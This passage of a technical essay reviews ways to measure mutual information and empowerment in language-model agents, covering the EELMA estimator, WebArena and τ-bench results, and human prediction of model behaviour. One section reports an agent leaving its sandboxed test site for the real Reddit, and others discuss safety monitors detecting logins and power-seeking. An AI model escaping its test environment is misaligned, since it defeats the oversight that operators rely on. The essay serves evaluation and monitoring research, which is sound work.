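In Gridworld, paraphrasing barely affected EELMA, while the average estimate from counting fell almost to zero, as expected when hardly any context repeats. An error of 0.048 bits is still about a third of the average value, so EELMA is better suited to comparing very different states than to making fine distinctions.

The Hanoi figures are hard to reconcile. The average estimate from paraphrased observations is too low by 0.27 bits, but the reported root-mean-square error across states is only 0.127. It can't be smaller than the error in the average if both weight the states the same way, so the figures may come from different training runs or use different weights. The paper's main text describes EELMA as robust to paraphrasing in both games, while its appendix says that performance in Hanoi "degrades substantially". The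 appendix seems more reliable. The paraphrases may be partly responsible, since one describes a stack of disks as "'quadruple', 'third', 'pair', and 'first'".

The error also depends on the text encoder. On paraphrased Gridworld, the smallest of three encoders, a MiniLM model, had the lowest error at 0.034 bits, compared with 0.045 and 0.054 for the other two. Using an encoder without fine-tuning roughly doubled the error compared with light fine-tuning, and heavier fine-tuning made training collapse. In the web experiments, three training runs on the same data gave estimates up to 0.12 bits apart, so anyone comparing two agents should train the estimator several times on each.

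Song and colleagues also asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge empowerment directly from a definition and a summary of the transitions. Its values were 10 to 25 times too high. But their prompt specified scores from 0 to 10, with examples such as 4.80, so much of that gap probably comes from the difference in scale.

### Using a model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every text it might write, so if the channel is a single model, we don't need to learn a scoring function to estimate mutual information.

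He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, use this to measure how much of a document survives in a summary. For $N$ documents $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a summary $z$ of document $x_i$, they average

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid x_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(z\mid x_l)}$$

over documents and summaries. The numerator is the probability that the model would write this summary from the right document. The denominator stands in for the overall probability of the summary, which nobody can calculate, by averaging over all the documents in the sample. To condition on the user's question, they include it in every term.

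Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, estimate the information between a model's written reasoning and its final output, given the prompt. They compare the output's probability given the reasoning that preceded it with its average probability over 16 samples of reasoning. All 16 come from the same prompt, so the context stays fixed.

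Like InfoNCE, both estimators have a maximum of $\log_2 N$ bits, or 4 bits for $N = 16$ samples, because the average includes the right document or reasoning. If the documents are very dissimilar, even mediocre summaries can reach this limit, because a few words are enough to tell which document a summary came from.

Poole and colleagues' proof implies that He and colleagues' estimator is too low on average, even with exact probabilities, although He and colleagues call it unbiased. They also replace negative estimates with zero, which raises the average. When the true value is zero, noisy estimates then average above zero. He and colleagues found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters can assign high probabilities to nonsense, so they mostly took the probabilities from a larger model of a different family. Before negative estimates are replaced, the result is still a lower bound, but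 a looser one if the larger model's probabilities fit the summaries badly.

Poole and colleagues also give an upper bound for cases where the probabilities are exact. It is the same as the lower bound except that it leaves the right document out of the average. The true value lies between the two bounds in expectation, and a wide gap between them means the sample is too small.

For a chain of agents with a short menu, one can avoid the ceiling altogether. With six methods, the overall probability of a program $c$ is a sum of six terms:

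$$p(c\mid s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,p(c\mid a,s)$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks method $a$. Only the programs need to be sampled, and the result measures how much information about the choice reaches the program. But this estimate requires one model that writes the program in a single pass and an interface that provides the probability of a given text. In *Learning to Choose*, several agents plan, edit, inspect and repair the program, so no single model's probabilities describe the whole step.

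### When contexts never repeat

Ordinary records almost never contain the same full state twice. There are two ways to deal with this.

The first approach is to repeat the same context deliberately. An experimenter saves a copy of everything the later agents will read, restores it before each run, and picks the method at random. With 6 methods and about 50 runs of each, counting outcomes gives a usable estimate, and because the experimenter imposes the choice, the result also has a causal interpretation. This takes about 300 runs to estimate the mutual information for a single state. The environment must also be restorable, which rules out chains that send emails or change a live database unless a test copy is available.

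The second is to use each context once and rely on a model to generalise from one to another, as both EELMA and the decoder do. If the decoder fails to generalise, its predictions on new contexts get worse and the lower bound drops, so the estimate is too low. If EELMA fails to generalise, its two scores may be off by different amounts, and the estimate may be too high or too low.

A decoder therefore seems the better choice whenever the probabilities of the actions are known. They are known if the experimenter draws the method at random, and then one run per context is enough. If the policy chooses the method, the experimenter can estimate the probabilities by sampling the same decision many times without running the rest of the chain. With 100 samples and six methods, estimating the entropy from counts gives a value about 0.04 bits too low, which is acceptable for a lower bound because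 it only makes the bound more conservative.

### Formal limits and benchmarks

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that no estimator can escape. Suppose a procedure turns $N$ samples, at least 50 of them, into a lower bound that is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Then, with a probability of at least 96%, the bound it produces is no higher than

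$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}.$$

This is because a small sample can't distinguish a large set of values from a very large one. If a variable has many more than $N^2$ equally likely values, $N$ samples will probably contain no repeats, whether the number of values is a hundred times $N^2$ or a trillion times $N^2$. A cautious procedure has to allow for the smaller number, which limits the entropy, and hence the mutual information, that can be certified.

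This limit hardly matters for a menu of six methods, where the true value can't exceed 2.58 bits and even 50 samples allow a lower bound of up to 18.5. But whole texts may share hundreds of bits with their source, and guaranteeing 100 bits in this way would take at least 90 trillion samples. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other, which can produce large values from a realistic number of samples. As with EELMA, the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

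The theorem applies to procedures that assume nothing about the distribution. Benchmarks test estimators on particular distributions whose mutual information is known. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared nearest-neighbour methods, neural bounds such as InfoNCE, and estimators based on generative models. They found "no universal winner", since each class beat the others on some tests. One of the basic obstacles they list is that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information.

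Low mutual information is easier to estimate. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) generated ten sets of 10,000 image pairs with known mutual information between 0.03 and 1.39, and the estimates from every estimator tested rose with the true value. High dimensionality is a separate obstacle. *When Does Text Inform?* gives a cautious rule for nearest-neighbour estimation of at most $\sqrt{N/2}$ dimensions for $N$ samples. Under this rule, a sentence vector of 384 numbers would require about 295,000 samples. The paper's more liberal limit of $N/5$ dimensions would still require 1,920.

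These benchmarks test estimators of the mutual information between two variables, with no third variable to hold fixed. An estimator that does well on them may still fail to separate the influence of an action from that of the context. To find out whether it can do this for a chain of agents, one has to test it on the chain itself.

### A procedure for a deployed system

For a system like the one in *Learning to Choose*, with a short menu of methods, the following procedure avoids most of these errors.

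1. **Fix the variables in advance.** List the methods, decide how finely to record the outcome, and write down what the context includes. An outcome record could contain the ranking of the inputs and whether the estimates converged, but it must not contain the name of the method.

2. **Randomise the choice in a test copy.** Take several hundred saved states from real sessions. In each one, draw a feasible method with known probabilities and hold the sample size and other settings fixed where the methods allow it. Save the drawn method, the program and the outcome.

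3. **Estimate with a decoder.** Train it on some sessions and test it on others, keeping all states from one session in the same group. Add the average log-probability of the correct method to the entropy of the draw. If these log-probabilities typically vary by 1 bit between independent runs, 100 test runs give a standard error of 0.1 bits.

4. **Check that the estimate can be zero.** Replace each recorded method with a fresh draw from the same probabilities, without running anything again, then retrain and test the decoder. The new methods had no influence on the outcomes, so any clearly positive result means that information is leaking from somewhere, such as a test session that also appears in the training data.

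5. **Check that it can be high.** Run a hand-written, correct program for each method in some of the states. If the estimate is still low, the methods give similar results or the decoder is too weak, and a low value for the real chain would not show that the agents garble choices.

6. **Compare the program with the choice.** Count how often the method that ran was the one drawn. A chain that always swaps two methods passes every other check.

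7. **Convert the result to the policy's own behaviour.** The value under random draws is a lower bound on the chain's average capacity over the tested states. For effective empowerment, weight each test run by the policy's probability of choosing that method divided by the experimenter's, adjust the decoder's probabilities by the same ratios, and use the policy's own entropy. If the policy nearly always picks one method, a few heavily weighted runs will dominate the average, so the estimate needs a wider margin of error.

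## Measured empowerment of language-model agents

Song and colleagues built EELMA to measure an agent's abilities without scoring it on particular tasks. Benchmarks need people to write tasks and check the results, and they don't measure abilities that no task covers. Song and colleagues reasoned that an agent whose actions strongly determine what happens later should be well placed to succeed at almost anything, so its effective empowerment could serve as a measure of its general capability.

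### The capability hypothesis

The mathematical argument assumes that rewards fall uniformly at random over all states of the environment, so that any state is as likely as any other to be the one somebody wants. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state, and that it picks a course of action with a probability that rises exponentially with the expected reward. From these assumptions, and a theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Song and colleagues derive

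$$\sqrt{\mathcal E}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\;\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\left(R_t+\frac1\beta\ln\frac1{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal E$ is the effective empowerment, $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\pi$ gives the probability of the action taken, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent favours rewarding actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

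This bound is weaker than the hypothesis. The second term in the sum is a bonus for acting unpredictably, so an agent that earns no reward can satisfy the bound by acting at random. The bound also holds only in the limit where distant rewards count as much as immediate ones, whereas EELMA gives more weight to near steps. The bound therefore doesn't establish that empowerment tracks performance, so Song and colleagues test this by comparing EELMA's estimates with the average discounted reward, which is higher when an agent reaches its goal in fewer steps.

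The two games come close to meeting the assumption about rewards, because the goal is drawn at random each time. Websites do not, because an error page and a completed order both count as states, but hardly anyone asks for an error page.

### Games

In Gridworld, empowerment was lowest when immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares. It was higher when there was a way out and highest when the agent could move the boxes. Legal moves scored well above illegal ones, which leave the board unchanged.

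The researchers then varied the agent across 1,600 runs on a 4-by-4 grid with six movable boxes and 800 runs of Tower of Hanoi with four disks. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before each move had the largest effect.

| Change to the agent | Game | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning removed | Gridworld | 0.19 → 0.01 bits |
| Step-by-step reasoning removed | Tower of Hanoi | 0.29 → 0.09 bits |
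| Memory of the last three steps added | Tower of Hanoi | about 0.3 → 0.4 bits |

Empowerment rose with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but not in Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini. Across these models, empowerment was positively correlated with reward.

Another test compared the agents' effective empowerment with capacity, its maximum possible value, which the researchers calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below capacity, and the agents' rewards fell too. The comparison is useful because low effective empowerment alone could mean either that the game offers few options or that the agent fails to use them.

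Part of the link with reward may come from the agent's goal instead of the effects of single actions. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a large grid, its goal is equally often to the north, south, east or west, and it always walks straight there. Its first step then gives 2 bits of information about where it ends up, because the goal determines both, even though the agent could have stepped the wrong way first and still arrived. Unless the context includes the goal, both consistent pursuit of a goal and influence therefore raise the estimate. This applies to the reference values for Tower of Hanoi, which depend only on the positions of the disks. Including the effect of goal pursuit probably makes the estimate a better guide to ability but a worse guide to cause and effect.

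### Web tasks

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on private copies of websites, such as finding the price range of a printer in an online shop. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four of its sites. These models are all well behind those of late 2026. To have enough runs for training EELMA, the researchers added goals written by a language model, but they left those runs out of the rewards. They published detailed figures for three of the models:

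| Site | Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 0.032 | 0.417 |
| GitLab | GPT-4o | 14.4% | 0.063 | 0.508 |
| GitLab | o3 | 12.2% | 0.035 | 0.383 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.421 |
| Reddit | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.710 |
| Reddit | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.387 |
| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 0.046 | 0.356 |
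| Shopping Admin | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 0.069 | 0.455 |
| Shopping Admin | o3 | 17.0% | 0.060 | 0.362 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.496 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.688 |
| Shopping | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.553 |

The paper reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and reward on the first three sites. It uses its symbol for rank correlation, but these appear to be ordinary linear correlations. A rank correlation across four models without ties cannot fall between 0.8 and 1, and the linear correlations for the three models in the table are 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83. The rank correlations for those three models are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, because o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini on GitLab and Reddit but had lower empowerment. With only three points, two unrelated quantities would show a linear correlation at least as strong as 0.94, whether positive or negative,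 more than one time in five.

The choice of discounted reward also matters. Across the four sites, o3 completed 15.1% of its tasks, GPT-4o 14.0% and GPT-4o-mini 10.8%. But o3 and GPT-4o-mini had the same average empowerment, 0.42 bits, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o. The estimates mainly show that GPT-4o had the most influence per step, and a reader could not have inferred from them that o3 completed the most tasks.

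On the Shopping site, there was no clear relation between empowerment and task completion. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest empowerment of the three and completed the most tasks. Song and colleagues suggest that these tasks require reasoning about prices, so an agent can get to the right page and still give the wrong answer. This is plausible, but they did not test it by separating the tasks that involve numbers from the rest.

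With all sixteen combinations of model and site pooled, the rank correlation drops to 0.39, below the roughly 0.5 needed for conventional significance. Song and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that empowerment "strongly correlates with average task performance". Pooling also mixes differences between agents with differences between sites. All three models in the table scored higher on Shopping than on Shopping Admin, perhaps because a click on Shopping changes more of the page. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) holds that empowerment can be meaningfully compared across systems only if the level of detail in the outcomes is reported and kept the same, which is hard to do for two different websites.

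The rewards are also an imperfect measure. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, finds that WebArena results depend heavily on the software around the model, including how it presents pages and stores past steps. It also warns that faulty answer checks and ambiguous instructions can distort scores, and recommends an audited version of the benchmark.

### Leaving the test site

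Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on the Reddit tasks, but its empowerment was similar to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs (40.6%), it left the test site, a copy of Reddit. Most of its visits outside the site (130) were to the real reddit.com, while 49 were to blank browser pages and 41 to Reddit's help site. Song and colleagues call leaving the site "jailbreaking", but they also think the model often confused the copy with the real Reddit.

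They describe the estimate as artificially inflated, but it fits the definition, because the model's actions did determine which pages came next, even though this didn't help with the task. Someone monitoring the agent for safety would want to know that it had left the test site, but they couldn't tell this from the average, because two models that mostly stayed on the site scored about the same.

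### Invented tool calls

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a retailer. The agent has to use software tools to help the customer. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Domain | Tasks | Completed, depending on model | Empowerment at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 28–34% | 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits |
| Retail | 115 | 3–7% | Higher for smaller models |

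In the airline domain, empowerment and reward ranked the three models in the same order. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, and the best and worst pass rates differed by only about three tasks.

In the retail domain, the smaller models invented tool calls, and different calls produced different error messages, which EELMA counted as influence. Suppose a model makes five invalid calls equally often, and each error message repeats the call that caused it. The mutual information between call and message is 2.32 bits, although nothing has changed for the customer, whereas a model that always makes the one correct call scores 0.

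The result identifies the action, as in the grid world of *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where each move between two cells can come from only one action. The mutual information then equals the entropy of the actions, so it simply measures how varied the actions are.

This undercuts one of the main arguments for using empowerment. Song and colleagues compared it with simpler statistics from the same runs, which they expected to do worse because an agent can visit many states without controlling where it goes. These are the rank correlations with discounted reward:

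| Measure | WebArena | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states visited | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Ratio of unique states | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment does best in both columns, but the τ-bench figure pools six points from two very different domains, airline and retail. If all three airline points ranked above all three retail points on both measures, with the airline points in the same order and the retail points in reverse order, the rank correlation would still be 0.77. So the 0.71 mostly reflects the difference between airline and retail tasks and gives little information about which model is better.

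Entropy is safer to use as an upper limit on empowerment than as a substitute for it. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses it as an upper limit to train writing assistants to fill in text that the person would predictably have written anyway.

### Deciding which outcomes count

If the record had listed every failed call only as "rejected", the five invalid calls would have contributed 0 bits. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026) define outcomes in this coarser way in *SynAct*. They run an agent several times on the same task, find states that recur across runs, and calculate the mutual information between the agent's action in each of those states and how the run ended. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, the outcome is the set of calls the agent made to tools that change records, so runs that differ only in their error messages have the same outcome.

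Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, likewise restrict which outcomes count, because an agent can otherwise score high by changing "controllable but meaningless variables". They trained agents to maximise empowerment in Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, and counted only the contents of the agent's inventory. If they had counted health, an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to injure itself. With the restriction, agents learned to make tools and to build shelters at night.

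Other measures of empowerment need such restrictions too. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that an agent can have any amount of empowerment over something irrelevant, and *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), a research agenda, expects gaps between empowerment and task reward to be "common rather than exceptional". But restricting the outcomes requires someone to decide which changes matter, and EELMA was attractive because it didn't require this.

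### The login case

The same scores can be assigned to single actions, which might help a monitor find the moments when an agent gains access to something. To test this, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the Shopping Admin site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o failed all 20 attempts without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed all 182 of its attempts.

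| What the agent typed | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Username or password, averaged by run | 0.268 bits | −0.094 bits |
| Password only, averaged by run | 0.154 bits | −0.112 bits |
| Username only, averaged by action | 0.448 bits | 0.170 bits |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The third is not, as there were only 22 invalid usernames.

This is good evidence that EELMA can pick out consequential actions that earn no reward and that nobody labelled in advance, but weaker evidence that its score measures a gain in reach. Valid usernames scored higher than valid passwords, although a username alone doesn't give access to anything. This may be because an agent that types the right username usually goes on to log in, so the username predicts what follows.

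Rare actions can also score high without giving the agent more options, as the rarely chosen method did in the chain of agents. Suppose nine in ten login attempts succeed, one in ten locks the account permanently, and the pages seen after a success never overlap with those seen after a lockout. The lockout then scores 3.32 bits, and a successful login scores 0.15 bits.

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate the maximum empowerment available in each state, which is closer to reach. In their simulated football game, the estimate rises as a robot approaches the ball and drops when the robot kicks the ball away. They also adapted EELMA's method to robots and found its estimates reasonable but noisy, showing only coarse trends. They judged this by eye because the true values are unknown.

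A practical alarm would also need few false positives, and Song and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate. GPT-4o's actions averaged 0.455 bits on the ordinary Shopping Admin site, more than the 0.268 bits for a valid login entry. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ, but many ordinary clicks might trigger an alarm set at the login level.

The score also cannot show whether an action was allowed. The agent in this test needed to log in to do its job, and the prompt printed for the web experiments gives the address of the page with the passwords. *SysAdmin* (2026) measures power-seeking with language models as judges, which can take permission into account because they read the agent's instructions. Unlike the score, the judges need a list of what to look for, such as acquiring resources or hiding actions, and they flagged too much until the researchers corrected for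 it with human ratings.

Liu and colleagues put the idea of consequential actions to a more practical test. They used mutual information to choose which decisions to show Claude Opus, which acted as the expert and wrote a short rule for the agent to follow when it failed. With eight runs per task, the score can distinguish decisions that lead to different failures even if no run succeeds. In a crafting game, every run had failed on 20 of the 49 tasks selected for one model. This sensitivity to different kinds of failure is an advantage here, although it made EELMA's estimates misleading in the retail domain.

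The rules improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, by 11.7 percentage points on average. The contribution of mutual information is less clear. In one comparison, choosing decisions by mutual information raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.2 for choosing at random and 6.8 for choosing by the entropy of the actions. Under the final procedure, however, all the selection methods did about equally well after one round.

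## What an output carries and what its reader can use

EELMA's estimates depend on what a trained network can extract from a record. A person or program acting on the same record may extract much less or draw the wrong conclusion. A single value in bits can therefore fail to distinguish whether the output varies with the action, whether an ideal reader could recover the action from it, and whether the actual reader does.

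Suppose a system picks one of four statistical methods, each equally often, and then shows the user a results page. The user knows the methods' names but not the code numbers the developers gave them.

| What the page shows | Varies with the method? | Bits for an ideal reader | Bits for this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Analysis complete" | No | 0 | 0 |
| The family of the method, with two methods in each family | Yes | 1 | 1 |
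| The code number of the method | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| The name of the method | Yes | 2 | 2 |

Mutual information measures what an ideal reader would learn from an output. This reader knows every probability in the problem, knows which code number goes with which method, and can do any calculation. Mutual information is therefore the same whether the output gives a method's name or its code number, although the user, who doesn't know the codes, learns nothing from the number.

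### Signalling and listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) draws a similar distinction for artificial agents that learn to send each other messages. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour.

Speaker consistency measures signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Causal influence of communication measures listening. To calculate it, an experimenter imposes each possible message in turn and computes the mutual information between the imposed message and the recipient's action, treating each game separately to keep the context fixed. Instantaneous coordination, an older measure, pools the games and can therefore miss listening. If the best reply to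 a message depends on the payoffs, the pooled value can be zero even though the recipient uses every message.

The experiment used simple games for two agents. In each round, both agents saw two payoff tables filled with random numbers, exchanged messages, and then acted at the same time. Each agent's payoff depended on both actions, so it was useful to know what the other agent was about to do. The messages did carry information about the sender's next action:

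| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2 actions (bits) | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Random messages delivered instead of the real ones | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

Speaker consistency was about as high when the other agent received only random messages as when it received the real ones. The real messages could not have helped anyone when they weren't delivered, so their usefulness can't explain why they matched the speaker's actions.

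After normal training, the recipients mostly ignored the messages too. Causal influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the games with two actions, 98% of those with four and 99.9% of those with eight. (The published minimum is not zero. With four possible messages it is 1.386 nats, the natural logarithm of 4, so the values seem to include the entropy of the imposed messages. Subtracting it leaves an average influence of about 0.03 bits in the games with two actions.)

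The correlation came from the design of the agents. A single network produced both the action and the message, and its last shared layer grouped together situations that called for the same action. Any output connected to that layer will tend to vary with the action, even without training. Lowe and colleagues expect this to happen occasionally in other systems, since shared layers are common.

The recipients also had little to gain from listening. A classifier given the payoff tables could predict the other agent's action about as well without the message as with it. The message was informative mainly to someone who had not seen the tables, much like the sensor reading of the robot that follows arrows.

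To find out whether an output affects what a user or a program does, an experimenter has to change the output and observe the response. Removing it is a poor test, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. For the results page, the experimenter could instead show the page from a different run. A changed response still doesn't show that the recipient understood the output, because messages would have as much causal influence on a recipient that reversed their meaning as on one that interpreted them correctly.

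### Influence in a conversation

Transcripts of ordinary conversations contain no imposed messages. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, estimate from such transcripts how much one speaker's words help to predict another's. Their measure, semantic transfer entropy, is

$$\text{STE}_{Y\to X}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(X\mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-)-\log_2 p(X\mid X^-,Z^-)\right].$$

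Here $X$ is what one speaker says next, $X^-$ is what that speaker said before, $Y^-$ is what the other speaker said before, and $Z^-$ is what anyone else said. The quantity is a conditional mutual information and resembles a single term of the directed information.

A small language model computes both probabilities. For the second, the researchers block the model's attention from the new utterance to the source's messages but leave the rest of the conversation in place. Deleting the messages would have changed how the model represents everything after them.

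In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, transfer averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. It was higher from the persuader in 98% of the conversations. This doesn't show that the persuasion worked, and the donation records were too uneven to test whether donations correlated with the measure. Personal stories and appeals to credibility were associated with lower transfer, but the researchers point out that they may still be effective, because a story can move someone without making their next sentence easier to predict.

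More transfer isn't always better. In motivational interviewing, a therapy that tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change, transfer from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in 23 low-quality sessions and 0.76 in 110 high-quality ones. Goodall and colleagues had predicted this because a good therapist in this tradition follows the client's lead.

The measure shows predictive dependence, which a shared topic or background can produce without any influence. Its absolute values depend on the language model that supplies the probabilities, although the main findings held for three different models. The paper suggests applying the measure to conversations between people and AI systems but does not test it there. High transfer from an assistant to its user would be hard to interpret, because copying a figure from the assistant's answer would add to the measure whether the figure was right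 or wrong.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to the reader's computational limits. Its starting example is encrypted messages from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them.

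Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction rules that a reader is able to follow. Each rule $f$ takes an output $o$, or no output at all (written $\varnothing$), and gives a probability for every action. The usable information is the improvement in the reader's best predictions:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(O\to A)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](a)\right]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[o](a)\right]$$

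Each term is the average surprise, in bits, under the best rule available. Here "inf" means the lowest value that any rule in the set can reach or approach. If the set contains every possible rule, the two terms are ordinary entropies and their difference is the mutual information.

Usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Suppose a system's log has 10,000 lines and the name of the method appears only on line 7,312. A user who reads just the first page gets no usable information about the method. A search tool that moves the line to the top raises the usable information to 2 bits, although it can't add mutual information. A good summary or display can therefore help a reader even if it discards most of the original.

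Unlike mutual information, usable information is asymmetric. A statistician who knows the method may easily predict what a results table will look like, but struggle to identify the method from the table.

Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove error bounds that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ samples when the prediction rules come from typical simple families. McAllester and Stratos's limit doesn't rule out these bounds, because the estimate doesn't have to include information that only a more capable reader could extract.

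The value is never negative under this definition, because a reader who makes the best use of her rules can always ignore the output. Real readers sometimes use an output when they would do better to ignore it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the corresponding score for a single case can be negative, which means the model would have predicted better without the input.

### A test for one reader

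The same idea can serve as a test for a particular person. An experimenter draws the system's actions at random with known probabilities and shows the reader each output, along with the context she would normally have. She then gives a probability for each action the system might have taken. Her score is

$$H(A\mid\mathbf x)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 r(a\mid o,\mathbf x)\right],$$

where $\mathbf x$ is the context and $r(a\mid o,\mathbf x)$ is the probability she gave to the action the system really took. This is the Barber–Agakov bound with a person as the decoder, so on average the score can't exceed the mutual information. A score of zero is what someone would get by ignoring the output and giving the probabilities that the context alone supports.

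With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 2 bits and some typical readers would score as follows:

| How the reader answers | How often her favourite is right | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 on every action | – | 0 |
| 0.7 on the true action every time | Always | 1.49 |
| 0.97 on a favourite, 0.01 on each other action | Always | 1.96 |
| 0.97 on a favourite, 0.01 on each other action | Half the time | −1.34 |
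| 0.5 on a favourite, the rest spread evenly | Half the time | 0.21 |

A reader who is right half the time does better than the one-in-four rate expected by chance. But if she gives her favourite a probability of 0.97, she loses 6.64 bits on each mistake, and her average score is negative, which is worse than if she had never seen the output. She would need to be right about 70% of the time to reach zero. With the same guesses at a confidence of 0.5, she would average 0.21 bits. The output may carry the full 2 bits of mutual information in either case, so a negative score is evidence about the reader and the presentation.

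A low score doesn't show that the output misled her, since she may have held the wrong belief beforehand. The experimenter should also ask for her probabilities before she sees the output. The difference between the two scores measures how much the output helped her, but it is not a lower bound on the mutual information. If she starts out 97% sure that the system always takes the same action and then identifies every action perfectly, she improves by 4.99 bits, although the output carries only 2 bits.

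Under this scoring rule, a reader always expects her best score from reporting what she believes. The rule heavily penalizes a reader who is certain and wrong, so the answer form should set a minimum probability of, say, 1%, as with a software decoder. Confident readers also need more trials. For the reader who scored −1.34, the standard error after 100 predictions would be 0.33 bits.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

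*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a related experiment with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer that GPT-4, now an old model, had given. They predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The experiment used 50 original questions, each with seven changed versions.

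| Change to the question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
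| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. No comparison group made the predictions twice without an explanation, so some of the gain could come from seeing the question a second time. The paper's abstract says that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models, but these figures support at most a small improvement for people.

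Participants' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The scale doesn't translate into probabilities, but suppose the average ratings meant 70% and 90% confidence in every prediction, and that yes and no were equally likely. The participants' score on the reader's test would then have fallen from 0.01 to −0.31 bits, even though they were right slightly more often.

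Participants did worse than a coin toss on the questions with a reversed assumption, with 36% accuracy. They must have made systematic errors, and swapping every prediction would have raised their accuracy to 64%.

The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. Some participants found a criterion in the explanation that also applied to the new question, while others relied on a detail that was irrelevant to it. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where a persuasive explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

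Language models were a poor substitute for the human readers. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. The models' predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. Part of the difference may arise because the models could decline to predict, while people had to guess. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanations, but also notes that studies with people are hard to scale.

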